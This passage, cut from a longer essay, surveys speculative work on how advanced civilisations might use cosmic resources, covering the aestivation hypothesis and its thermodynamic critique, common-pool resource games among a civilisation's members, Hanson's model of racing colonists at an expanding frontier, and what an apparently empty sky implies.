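They could instead share the 25 equally and get 12.5 each, which is still more than either could produce alone. Equal shares don't always work, though. If A had 9 units of matter and B had 1, the hole would have an entropy of 100, and A would refuse an equal share of 50 because it could produce 81 alone. Dividing the entropy in proportion to mass would give A 90 and B 10. But if the matter belonged to everyone, A would have no right to leave with 9 units, so it couldn't use this argument against equal shares.

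Dividing by mass also gives nothing to people who own no matter, including those born after the agreement. And the game has no way to count the losses of someone who wanted the stars to stay where they were. Dai thought the square law meant the universe could support far more life than people usually estimate, but he wasn't sure what followed ethically. Wanting as many lives as possible is a strong reason to support pooling, but people who care about the worlds that would go into the hole may want to prevent it.

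## Spending resources now or waiting for a colder universe

A civilisation can use a black hole as a cold place to put its waste heat. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation that instead saves its energy until the whole sky is colder than a black hole. They call this aestivation, which means sleeping through a hot season. They offer it as an answer to the Fermi question of why we see no signs of aliens. Older civilisations may already have claimed much of the universe and be waiting for it to cool.

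### The argument for waiting

The hypothesis rests on six assumptions:

- Some civilisations matured long before humanity.
- They can expand over large volumes and control what those volumes contain.
- They have solved their coordination problems.
- They can hold their territory against other civilisations.
- At least some of them aestivate.
- Aestivation is largely invisible.

Sandberg and colleagues think that early civilisations and wide expansion are likely, and that some civilisations probably aestivate because of the gain from waiting. They find it hard to judge whether civilisations can solve their coordination problems or hold their territory.

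The gain from waiting comes from Landauer's formula, under which each joule can erase twice as many bits at half the temperature. The background radiation is now at about 2.7 kelvin, and the accelerating expansion of the universe will cool it exponentially. The temperature of the sky will level off at about 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, because an accelerating universe has a horizon, beyond which nothing can ever reach us, and the horizon gives off faint radiation at that temperature. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the sky will get this cold in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule saved until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. The mass-energy of the Earth could then power about a hundred times as much computation as that of the whole observable universe could now.

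The final temperature also gives the civilisation a reason to stop waiting. If the sky kept cooling forever, the civilisation would always gain by waiting a little longer, so it would never compute anything.

### How slowly to spend the stock

A civilisation warms itself when it computes. One with a radius of 50 megaparsecs, using a single watt, would settle at about 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvin, ten quintillion times the temperature of the final sky. The heat a surface radiates grows with the fourth power of its temperature, so as long as the civilisation is much warmer than the sky, using energy at 1/10,000 of the rate cuts its temperature to a tenth. Erasing a bit then takes a tenth of the energy, so the same stock of energy erases ten times as many bits.

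The table compares three plans for a supercluster-sized civilisation that turns its ordinary matter into energy.

| Plan | Power | Temperature | Time to use the stock | Bits erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5.7 × 10²¹ watts | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ kelvin | 10³³ years | 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ |
| Slow | 10¹⁰ watts | 10⁻⁸ kelvin | 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years | 10⁹³ |
| Slowest | 10⁻⁷⁵ watts | 10⁻³⁰ kelvin | More than 10¹²⁹ years | 10¹¹⁵ |

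Sandberg and colleagues give 10⁸⁰ erasures for the fast plan, but the power, time and temperature they state imply about 2.5 × 10⁹⁰.

On the fast plan, the whole civilisation uses about as much power as a dim red dwarf star gives off, and finishes before its protons decay. On the slow plan, it uses about as much as a large power station produces. On the slowest plan, the heat from each erasure takes about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away. Sandberg and colleagues consider the slow plan more realistic than the slowest, because below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin most storage errors come from quantum tunnelling instead of heat, so further cooling does little to prevent them. The sky will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years.

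The same stock could erase about 7 × 10⁸⁴ bits at today's temperature. The fast plan therefore erases about 360,000 times as many bits as using the stock now, and the slow plan about 270 million times as many. Only the slowest plan achieves the gain of 10³⁰. The slow and slowest plans also need matter to last far longer than the 10³⁴ years that physicists are confident of.

If the decay of matter sets a deadline, the civilisation's energy, time and size all limit how many bits it can erase. Doubling its energy would let it erase 68% more bits, and doubling its time 19% more. Doubling its radius would add 41%, because a larger surface can shed the same heat at a lower temperature.

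### Patience as a product of coordination

Sandberg and colleagues give several reasons to expect advanced civilisations to be patient. Those that have removed most threats to their survival have less reason to fear dying out before a later benefit arrives. Impatient civilisations may never start projects that take as long as intergalactic travel, so the ones that spread furthest would tend to be patient. Advanced civilisations may also have learned most of what they can from the present universe, and the wait won't seem long to them if they sleep through it.

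A patient civilisation can have impatient members, especially if they are short-lived. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that waiting requires enough coordination to overcome differences in members' time preferences, which is one reason they assume that the civilisation has solved coordination. They treat it as a single actor, so they show what it would gain by waiting but not how its members would come to agree.

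Small differences in patience are enough to divide the members. A gain of 10³⁰ over 1.4 trillion years is growth of about one part in 20 billion a year. If the gain builds up steadily, members with a higher discount rate than this will want to compute now, and those with a lower rate will want to wait until the end. Suppose one member discounts the future by one part in 10 billion a year and another by one part in 30 billion. Both are extraordinarily patient by human standards, but the first wants to use the stock immediately and the second wants to save it for over a trillion years. Under a bargain that lets their weights shift over time, the more patient member would eventually decide what to do with the stock, unless the other had already used it.

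The risk of collapse has the same effect as a discount rate. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Sandberg says that civilisations seem to collapse through bad luck, at a rate that doesn't rise with age, so they have a kind of half-life. A civilisation with a constant risk of collapse would need a half-life of more than about 14 billion years to expect any gain from waiting a trillion years. Sandberg suggests keeping backup civilisations, which could resettle the territory of any that failed. The savings would survive too only if the backups left them unspent when they took over.

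Even if all members are patient, they still have to trust each other. Suppose a million members share the stock equally, but any of them could seize all of it during the wait. Even if waiting brings a gain of 10³⁰, a member should wait only if each of the others is at least 99.994% likely to hold back. This is one reason Sandberg and colleagues expect a sleeping civilisation to leave automatic guards, which might also stop young civilisations from launching self-replicating probes.

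If another mature civilisation wanted only the resources, the guards could deter an invasion by threatening to destroy those resources. The threat wouldn't work on invaders who wanted the resources destroyed, perhaps because they expected the sleepers to use them to create suffering.

Guards with that much power are also dangerous to the members. In the interview, Sandberg says a singleton might prevent a civilisation from destroying itself, but could lose much of the future's value if it restricted people's autonomy or had even slightly bad goals. He also asks whether people could make contracts to be woken in a billion or a trillion years and be fairly certain that someone would honour them. If they could, owners with different goals could each save their own share, and the civilisation could wait without becoming a single agent.

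### Erasing bits without the sky

Bennett and colleagues object that this argument gets the physics of erasure wrong. Sandberg confirmed that they had summarised his reasoning fairly. He and his co-authors also helped them by email with the model they built from that reasoning, but did not endorse the result.

The model has four parts: a memory tape that fills with random bits as a computer makes errors, a machine that erases the tape, a store of energy, and the sky. For waiting to help, Bennett and colleagues have to assume that the store can supply a huge amount of work but absorb almost no entropy. The entropy of N random bits, Nk ln 2, can then go only into the sky. Adding that much entropy to a sky at temperature T takes NkT ln 2 joules of heat, and the store has to supply this energy. Erasing the same bits under a colder sky takes less energy, so the store lasts longer.

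Most matter isn't like this store. Bennett and colleagues distinguish a reservoir, which is a finite system that the civilisation controls, from a bath, which is effectively infinite and has a temperature the civilisation can't set. A reservoir with less than its maximum entropy can absorb more entropy. This shortfall is its negentropy, and each bit of it can erase one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the sky. The two metal blocks at 400 and 100 kelvin, for example, can erase as many bits today as in a trillion years. Hanson writes in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* that a civilisation can use the negentropy it already has "without any penalty for early withdrawal".

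Errors may be rarer in a cold computer, but Bennett and colleagues don't count this as a reason to wait, because a civilisation can cool its computers now and recover the negentropy later.

### A hot block under a cooling sky

The temperature of the sky does matter once a reservoir has the same temperature throughout. The reservoir can then power erasures only by letting heat flow into the sky. Bennett and colleagues calculate how many bits it can erase before it is as cold as the sky:

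N = C/(k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

Here C is the heat needed to warm the reservoir by one degree, T_R is its starting temperature and T is the temperature of the sky.

Suppose the reservoir is a block at 300 kelvin that takes one joule to warm by one degree, and the sky is at 3 kelvin. As the block cools to 3 kelvin, it gives up 297 joules. If all this energy reaches the sky as heat, the sky's entropy rises by 297/3, or 99 joules per kelvin. The block's entropy falls by only about 4.6 joules per kelvin, 4.6 being the natural logarithm of 100. Total entropy can't fall, so the civilisation can remove up to the difference, 94.4 joules per kelvin, from its memory. This is the value of the bracket in the formula, and it corresponds to about 10²⁵ bits.

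If the civilisation waits until the sky is at 0.03 kelvin, the bracket rises to about 9,990. The same block can then erase about 10²⁷ bits, 106 times as many.

A civilisation that uses the block now can't get this gain by exploiting each later drop in the sky's temperature. If it cooled the block to 3 kelvin and waited for the sky to reach 0.03 kelvin, it would add another 94.4 to the bracket's value. If it instead used the block at ten stages, with the sky cooling by the same factor each time, it would add only 1.2 in total, and with a hundred stages only 0.11. Halving the size of each drop doubles the number of drops but cuts the yield from each to about a quarter. Using the block now and at every small drop afterwards therefore yields little more than 94.4, while saving it until the sky reaches 0.03 kelvin yields 9,990.

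### Why control comes before waiting

Even in this case, the civilisation can start early if it keeps its waste heat. Suppose it has a second, identical block at 3 kelvin, and insulates both blocks from the sky. An engine between them can erase bits until both are at 151.5 kelvin, which yields about 3 in the same units as the bracket. When the sky has cooled to 0.03 kelvin, the two blocks can provide another 10,081. They would have provided 10,084 if left alone until then, so the early erasures reduce the later yield by only the 3 units already used.

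If it had instead let the hot block cool into today's sky, it would have got 94 units now and lost nearly all of the 9,990 it could have had later. In this example, the civilisation can be active now, but it must still leave more than 99.9% of its erasures until the sky is colder. Bennett and colleagues therefore refute the claim that an efficient civilisation must sleep through the present, but one that wants as many erasures as possible may still do most of them in the distant future.

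It doesn't need to find a cold block either. Bennett and colleagues suggest building a large insulated container with nothing inside except background radiation. The trapped radiation is now a reservoir under the civilisation's control, and it can absorb entropy without losing it to the open sky. The civilisation can build more containers for as long as it can find more matter. It therefore has no reason to delay its erasures until two conditions hold:

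- It controls all the matter it can reach, and can prevent any wasteful flow of heat within that matter or between the matter and the sky.
- It has used up all the negentropy within that matter, so that everything has the same temperature.

Under these conditions, a civilisation with a reason to wait also has a reason to take control of resources first. Even cold, inert matter is worth claiming, because the civilisation can build containers from it. A patient, unified civilisation would therefore begin by expanding, and the territory its probes could reach might limit it long before the temperature of the sky did.

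A civilisation could also run on starlight while it expanded. Light that escapes from a star is lost anyway, so using it now doesn't reduce the resources the civilisation has saved for later. Hanson agrees that running computers slowly saves negentropy, but points out that computing slowly is a reason to start as soon as possible. He also argues that a civilisation would have to stay fairly active to watch for attacks and respond to them.

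Bennett and colleagues are cautious about applying their model to the distant future. The model treats the sky as an infinite heat bath, but the background radiation will become so thin that matter exchanges heat with it more and more slowly. Insulation has limits, and atoms have a finite size. At 10⁻³¹ kelvin, a photon mass of about 10⁻³⁵ electronvolts would matter, and experiments have so far ruled out only masses above 10⁻¹⁸ electronvolts. Any of these complications could undermine the case for waiting, even for a civilisation that meets both conditions.

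### A black hole as a sink and then a source

Dai has suggested that a civilisation could use a large black hole twice. While the hole is colder than the sky, the civilisation puts its waste heat into the hole. Once the sky is colder than the hole, the civilisation draws energy from the hole's radiation and releases its waste heat into the sky. Dai thinks this would allow about as much total computation as waiting, but much of it could happen earlier.

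If the civilisation in the table put its whole stock into one black hole, the hole could absorb about 10¹⁰⁷ bits of entropy. That is far more than the fast or slow plan could erase, but less than the slowest plan could.

Getting the energy back is harder, because large black holes radiate so weakly that any structure built to collect the energy might decay first. A smaller hole releases its energy sooner, since evaporation time grows with the cube of the mass. But to be colder than today's sky, a hole must have at least about 60% of the Moon's mass, and one that size takes roughly 10⁴⁴ years to evaporate. If matter lasts only about 10³⁴ years, no hole cold enough to be a sink today could return much of its energy in time. Dai's proposal therefore requires matter to last about as long as the slow plan requires.

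### What sleeping civilisations would look like

A sleeping civilisation wouldn't need to hide, because it would use very little energy. But it should still prevent a loss of resources when that takes fewer resources than it saves. Sandberg and colleagues use this principle to work out what astronomers might see.

A star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into radiation over its lifetime, so a civilisation that can convert matter into energy has little reason to stop stars from shining. Black holes are a larger loss for a civilisation that needs ordinary matter as building material, because about 2.5% of the matter that goes into new stars ends up in them. It could reduce this loss by adding dust to gas clouds so that they broke up into smaller stars. A galaxy that forms one solar mass of stars a year would need only about a hundred-thousandth of a solar mass of dust a year. We might not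 see the dust, but we could notice a shortage of heavy blue-white stars.

A civilisation that wanted as much mass-energy as possible, including dark matter, would have reason to prevent collisions that scatter the dark matter around galaxies. One that wanted its parts to stay in contact might pull superclusters together before the expansion of the universe separated them. Both projects would be very bright, and astronomers have seen no sign of either. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any sleeping civilisations near us either have little use for matter beyond their own region or don't need their distant parts to stay in contact. They suggest looking for processes that ought to scatter matter into intergalactic space but don't, and for structures held together by gravity that are more massive than standard cosmology predicts.

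An 80,000 Hours summary of an earlier interview with Sandberg describes another possibility, in which sleepers have outposts throughout the universe that we wouldn't notice until we broke their rules. This would be hard to test, because until then the universe would look much like an empty one.

A civilisation might also compute in the cold without waiting for the universe to cool. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, points out that a computer at 10 kelvin can perform 30 times as many erasures per joule as one at 300 kelvin, and that the outer parts of planetary systems are already that cold. He proposes searching there for swarms of computers, which he names after the astronomer V. I. Slysh. Around a star like the Sun, they would be roughly 100 to 3,000 times as far out as the Earth is. A cold computer would give off as much heat as a hot one using the same power, but at longer wavelengths,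 and it would need a large surface to do so, about 425 square metres per watt at 12 kelvin.

Garrett notes Wright's 2023 objection that waste heat from advanced technology is more likely to be warm. If building material is scarce, computers do best close to their star, because doubling the output of a complete shell around the star takes 16 times as much mass, whereas if energy is scarce, they do best far out in the cold. Garrett argues that we can't tell in advance which shortage would limit a real civilisation, and that astronomers have already searched thoroughly for warm waste heat. Observations could therefore provide some evidence about what a civilisation is short of.

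Existing surveys of nearby stars could reveal cold computers that use about 10²⁰ watts, around five million times humanity's power use. Garrett takes no position on whether civilisations wait, but says that even those that do would need machines to monitor and maintain their property. Those machines might use far less power than the surveys could detect, since the slow plan runs an entire supercluster on 10¹⁰ watts.

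*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that a civilisation could also do most of its computing in efficient local centres while sending probes and archives that need few resources to nearby stars. It could then expand inconspicuously, so we couldn't tell from a quiet sky whether it was saving its resources, using them slowly or still claiming more.

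## Competition between parts for territory and speed

A civilisation that waits for a colder universe has to stop its own members from using the stock in the meantime. The ten owners in the earlier example took everything in one move, but real users could draw on a stock repeatedly and might hold back today to have more later. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models such a game between two participants fishing the same waters. Matter and negentropy don't breed as fish do, so a version of the game in which the stock never grows better describes a civilisation's stock.

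### How fast several users empty one stock

Suppose N users share a stock, and each user's utility in a period is the logarithm of what they consume. The discount factor b is the value today of one unit of utility next period, so a user with b = 0.99 discounts the future by about 1% per period. Every user takes the same fraction a of the stock each period.

If this is the best plan for a user, moving a little consumption from this period to the next can't bring a gain. When a user already consumes c, one more unit adds 1/c to their utility now, because that is the slope of the logarithm. If they leave the unit in the stock, the other N − 1 users take their fractions of it next period and only 1 − (N − 1)a remains. By then the stock has shrunk and the user consumes (1 − Na)c, so each remaining unit adds 1/((1 − Na)c). Saving and consuming are equally good when

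1 − Na = b(1 − (N − 1)a)

Solving gives a = (1 − b)/(N(1 − b) + b), and the users together take N(1 − b)/(N(1 − b) + b) of the stock. Masoudi and Santugini (2014), in *Resource Extraction under Heterogeneous Growth in Demand*, prove the same result for two users. The table gives the results for b = 0.99.

| Users | Each takes per period | All take per period | Stock left after 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
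| 1 | 1% | 1% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.92% | 9.2% | 0.007% |
| 100 | 0.50% | 50% | Less than 10⁻²⁸ % |

The stock in the table disappears because most of what one user saves is available to the others, not because any user is greedy. Each user takes 1% of whatever the others leave in that period, and one of a hundred users takes only half as large a fraction of the stock as a sole owner would.

Adding users also increases the total taken in many other games. In *Strategic Exploitation of a Common-Property Resource under Uncertainty*, Antoniadou, Koulovatianos and Mirman (2007) prove this for games with a single equilibrium in which all users take the same fixed fraction of the stock, even if chance affects how the stock grows. If ten users became twenty and the total stayed the same, each would get half as much. An extra unit would then be worth more to each of them, so they would all take more.

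### What secure ownership changes

If the stock is instead divided into ten equal shares, and each user owns one that nobody else can touch, a unit that an owner saves is still there next period. The condition for the best plan therefore becomes 1 − a = b. Each owner takes 1% of their share, so together they take 1% of the whole, as a sole owner would, even though they have ten different goals and no common plan. Division therefore doesn't cause waste unless the parts of a civilisation can take what others save.

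In this example, a user of the shared stock would be equally well off with a private stock 1/550 the size of an equal share, so owners would gain from the division even if guarding their parts used up 99% of the matter. Much of this gain from security comes from the logarithm, because it makes consumption close to zero extremely bad and the shared stock soon leaves everyone close to zero.

Logarithmic utility also makes users cautious. Mitra and Sorger (2014), in *Non-cooperative resource exploitation by patient players*, consider utility functions that flatten out more slowly, such as the square root of consumption. Ten users with that function would take almost 99% of the stock in the first period even if they didn't discount the future. A sole owner with the same utility function and no discounting would have no best plan, because spreading the stock over a longer time would always be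 better. So users can rush to consume a stock solely because each expects the others to take what it leaves.

Sharing also favours impatient members. If two users have logarithmic utility and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, the patient one takes about 1% of the shared stock each period and the impatient one about 5%. The impatient user therefore ends up with 84% of the stock. Under the bargain that Millner and Heal describe, the patient member would gain influence over time, but here most of the stock is gone before that member can benefit from waiting.

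Expected growth makes the problem worse. Masoudi and Santugini suppose that demand will rise in one of two countries sharing a stock. If the countries cooperate, both use less now to save for when demand is higher. If they don't, the growing country still uses less now, but the other uses more because it expects less to be left later. A faction that announced plans to double its population could thus lead its neighbours to use up the common store faster.

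When matter is plentiful, though, sharing it may do no harm. *Harvesting the Commons* models people who harvest a renewable resource at some cost to themselves. If the population is small relative to those costs, they harvest at the best rate for the group even with open access, and property rights make no difference. A young civilisation with more matter than its machines can process might be similar. Its binding limit would be machines, so its parts would have little reason to fight over matter until they had built many more of them.

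### The race at the frontier

Matter that nobody has reached is harder to guard than matter that somebody already holds. *The current era is the only chance of setting up game rules* reports Sandberg's suggestion that a civilisation could probably enforce squatters' rights, which would let the first arrivals save what they find. These rights could stop the parts of a civilisation from wasting a shared stock, but they also make arriving first more valuable, so the parts may still race to claim it.

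Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, works out where this race would lead. He imagines colonists who send out "seeds", which could be small automated probes, to places with concentrated resources, such as stars. He calls these places oases. A seed that lands safely grows into a colony, which launches seeds of its own. His main assumptions are:

- An unclaimed oasis goes to whoever lands first, since it is hard to enforce property rights against seeds that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.
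- Colonists differ in their values, or their values can change, and colonies are free to act on them.
- All colonies have the same technology, which no longer improves.
- The expansion lasts long enough for the fastest lineages to pull ahead of the others.

In an example of how selection works, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of those left fail every 5 light years. A colony's growth rate falls over time, and it can launch 4 seeds after 10 years, 64 after 20 or 256 after 40. The table shows how far the colony can send its seeds in each case and still expect one to survive.

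| Years before launch | Seeds | Distance at which one survives | Years in flight | Average speed of the lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10 light years | 20 | 33% of light speed |
| 20 | 64 | 30 light years | 60 | 37.5% of light speed |
| 40 | 256 | 40 light years | 80 | 33% of light speed |

Colonies that wait 20 years lead the expansion. Another lineage could wait 40 years and send its seeds only 30 light years. Four seeds from each colony would survive, so the lineage would quadruple every generation, but it would advance at only 30% of the speed of light. After 10,000 years it would be 750 light years behind the leaders, and every oasis it reached might already have an owner.

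Hanson's general argument has the same form. If colonists at the leading edge could multiply, some of them could give up part of that growth to move faster, and their descendants would become the new leading edge. Speeds stop rising only when nobody can go faster without dying out. At that point, an average of one seed from each oasis survives to found another colony.

Colonists at the frontier therefore act as though they wanted to maximise the average speed of their lineage, whatever else they care about. Hanson finds that they will wait any length of time for an investment to pay off, as long as its returns keep up with the moving frontier. They also put a lot of resources into making seeds tougher. If one seed in a trillion survives a journey, halving the failure rate per light year raises the odds to one in a million, so one tougher seed is worth a million ordinary ones.

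Colonists can lose the race by launching too early. In the example, colonies that launch after 10 years fall behind because waiting another 10 would have given them 16 times as many seeds. Hanson concludes that, under fairly general conditions, colonists at the frontier launch seeds only when growth at their oasis starts to slow. If our descendants did the same, they wouldn't leave the solar system in earnest until its economy had passed its period of fastest growth.

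### Why speed becomes the binding limit

If the leading colonies in the example had twice as many seeds after 20 years, they could send them 35 light years, and the lineage's average speed would rise by about 4%. If their seeds flew 20% faster instead, the average speed would rise by about 14%. Extra matter that took more than 40 years to mine would not raise it. A frontier colony can therefore be limited by speed even when it is surrounded by unused matter and negentropy.

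A faster probe also needs disproportionately more energy. Accelerating a probe to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy as accelerating it to 99%, and over 1,000 light years it arrives only nine years sooner. A patient owner with no rivals would rarely use that much more energy to save nine years, but between two rivals those years could decide who gets the star.

The two rivals could agree in advance that each will take half the sky. But if settled colonies are easy to defend, the advantage that protects their savings from theft would also make a colony that lands in the wrong half hard to remove. To enforce the agreement, the rivals would therefore have to prevent such a launch, or hold something at home that the launcher would lose by breaking the agreement.

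According to Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a central government can enforce slow expansion while its home system is growing and inventing quickly, because it can overtake early deviants with richer and more advanced forces. Once growth and invention slow down, a colony that has left fast enough can stay out of reach. Long-range weapons are also less useful at a distance, because their targets have more time to move unpredictably. A civilisation that wants slow expansion must therefore establish the rule before growth and invention slow down, and every colonist must keep enforcing it on neighbours and descendants.

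Hanson thinks one or two colonists who want to win the race at any cost could be enough to make this fail, given enough generations of competition. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years, but he doesn't claim that this future is likely.

One of those assumptions is that seeds can't reliably travel a million light years in a single voyage. Crossing the Milky Way in hops of 30 light years takes over 3,000 generations, which gives selection plenty of time. But Sandberg and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them in which one solar system has enough resources to send colonising machines to nearly every solar system in a sizeable part of the visible universe. If that is possible, the founders could choose the speed and instructions of most probes themselves, and selection would act over few generations. Colonisers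 would also invest little in each system along the way, and only briefly, so even a race might leave most of the matter unused.

### Behind the frontier

Hanson's two papers describe the regions behind the frontier differently. In 1998 he expected most colonists there to keep the preferences of their racing ancestors and leave as soon as they could to try to catch up with the frontier. He compares the expansion to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Resources that allow fast growth would be gone, but those that take a long time to exploit, such as starlight and gas clouds, might be untouched. A few places might escape altogether.

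Hanson mentions that slower waves of colonists might follow the first and accept resources it ignored. If a second wave started from the same place and moved at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, it would cover less than half as much volume.

By 2008 Hanson thought the abandoned regions could fill up again. A racing lineage loses very little if a small fraction of its resources stays behind, so selection only weakly prevents this. A few colonists who remained at some oases could develop them and then settle the empty ones nearby. He assumes that defending a moderately developed oasis takes far fewer resources than conquering it, so the first settlers could keep their territory indefinitely. Their goals would depend on whatever habits the racing colonists happened to leave behind.

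These settlers would be much like the ten owners with private stocks. They could save without losing their savings to neighbours, and their long-term limit could again be negentropy or the decay of matter. One divided civilisation can have different binding limits in different places, with speed at the frontier and negentropy far behind it.

Competition can also produce unity on a smaller scale. Just behind the leading edge, colonists waste seeds by sending them to oases that others have already taken. Hanson suggests that related colonies might form "threads", groups that keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same place. Threads that coordinated well would gradually take over more of the frontier. Each thread might behave like a single agent, but its unity would come from a shared strategy for winning the race.

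### The case for staying close together

All this assumes that territory is worth having. The futurist John Smart proposes in his transcension hypothesis that as civilisations become more complex, they move into ever smaller and denser spaces rather than expanding, and eventually into something like black holes. A few astrophysicists have speculated that civilisations that had done this could connect instantly with one another.

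Cannell argues that faster thinking effectively slows light, which is a less speculative reason to stay close together. To minds that think a million times faster than ours, a 20-year flight to a nearby star would seem to take 20 million years. If such minds could double their number every year at home, they could multiply about a millionfold during the flight. They would therefore gain much more by growing at home than by travelling to distant stars, and they would be limited by signal delay, the density of their computers and how quickly they could get rid of heat.

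Growth at home can't continue at this rate for long, because the nearby matter runs out. The colonists in Hanson's model also stay while local growth is fast, then leave when it slows. Minds that want more resources would therefore eventually have a reason to expand. The inward view holds only if they prefer quick contact to more matter even when they can no longer grow at home.

Smart argues that the most complex networks in history have always moved towards smaller scales, and that civilisations may develop predictably, as embryos do. He acknowledges that this awaits a future science of networks. A commenter on his essay objects that people share a biological development but end up with very different beliefs and behaviour when they grow up in different cultures. Even if smaller computers are always better, a civilisation could build them around every star it reached.

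Even if most members of a civilisation turned inwards, a single group that preferred territory could claim the rest of the universe. Hanson quotes a similar argument by the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who thought that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves and only peaceful ones last long enough to colonise the galaxy. They recognised that this required every state and every individual within a civilisation to adapt "with very high precision".

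This objection defeats the inward view as a prediction about who will own distant galaxies, unless the civilisation is unified enough to stop anyone from leaving. It doesn't show that the members who stay are making a mistake. If they value quick conversation and can defend their home, they may lose nothing they want when others take the galaxies. They would still be taking a risk, because an expansionist group with a million times as much matter might overcome a defence that worked against equals.

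### Unified civilisations with rivals

A civilisation can prevent races between its own members and still have to race against outsiders. The case for waiting assumes that a civilisation can hold its territory. Sandberg and colleagues expect mature rivals to have roughly equal technology and resources. If invasion over interstellar distances were impractical or unprofitable, both sides could stop racing and save their resources.

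Suppose a border region contains 10 units of matter. If capturing it uses 15 units and defending it uses 1, neither side gains by attacking, and a stable border is likely. If capturing it uses only 5, each side has a reason to attack first or to consume the matter before the other gets it. Weapons that destroy matter without capturing it are useless for gaining resources, but a civilisation might still use them to remove a future threat.

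A larger civilisation can defend its border with a smaller share of its matter, because doubling its radius gives it about eight times as much matter but only four times as much border. Its distant border colonies would still have to act on rules set in advance, and following one of those rules might start a war with a civilisation that was unknown when the rule was set.

Two neighbours could also merge. They would save the matter they would otherwise use to guard against each other, and might gain more by pooling resources. But like any merging parties, they would need verification and enforceable agreements, and they would have no shared history to base trust on. Even a limited agreement not to cross the border would let both save matter without adopting a common goal.

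Civilisations that began as one could also come into conflict. An essay in Nautilus draws on evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that humanity could be more likely to be annihilated if it colonises the universe, even if there are no aliens. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies that this Hobbesian picture, in which groups without a common ruler live in fear of each other, is largely flawed. It warns that taking such arguments too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. Much of the disagreement depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage over interstellar distances, which nobody has been able to test.

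Much of the damage could happen before two civilisations meet. If they start a billion light years apart and both expand at 60% of the speed of light, they meet in the middle, ignoring the expansion of the universe. If one speeds up to 90%, the border moves 100 million light years in its favour. If both speed up, the border returns to the middle, but each has used about five times as much energy accelerating each kilogram of its probes. They can't agree to slow down, because neither knows the other is there.

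A civilisation might therefore race against rivals that don't exist. How fast it should go depends on how likely it thinks rivals are to exist, and on how much it would gain from speed without them. Sandberg and colleagues note that the earlier a civilisation starts, the larger the volume it can colonise. So even a patient, unified civilisation that was certain it was alone would have some reason to hurry.

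### What an apparently empty sky tells us

Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson later modelled civilisations of this kind in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). In their model, some civilisations expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilisations from arising there. Humanity seems to have appeared early in the history of the universe, given how long many stars will last. Hanson and his co-authors explain this by supposing that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, so a species like ours has to appear before then.

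We might expect to see such civilisations if they already existed. Because we don't see any, Hanson and his co-authors infer that these civilisations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light. They estimate that expanding civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume.

A fast civilisation arrives soon after the first light from it. If one started a billion light years away and expanded at half the speed of light, we could see its territory from Earth for a billion years before it reached us. At 99% of the speed of light, we could see it for only about 10 million years. These figures ignore the expansion of the universe, but they show that the fact that we see no one is strong evidence against slow, visible civilisations nearby and weak evidence against fast ones.

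The same observation fits very different accounts. There may be no other civilisations within view, or they may be dormant or hard to see. Hanson's 1998 paper suggests that a wave of colonists may have passed through our region long ago and left the solar system untouched. He cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, in which surrounding matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light. After such a wave, his model predicts that we would find a shortage of resources that allow rapid growth, perhaps some abandoned equipment, and a wall of active colonisation far away. But if some colonists usually stay behind and repopulate the region, as he argued in 2008, it should not look so empty.

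We can't tell from any of these accounts whether an expanding civilisation is unified. The 2021 model includes a speed for each civilisation but not how the civilisation chose it. A civilisation might expand as fast as possible either because it is divided and its members race each other, or because it is unified and fears rivals. Astronomers could learn more by finding several civilisations that all expanded much more slowly than their technology allowed. That would suggest that each could restrain its own members and wasn't very worried about outsiders. So far, astronomers have found no civilisation whose speed they could measure.
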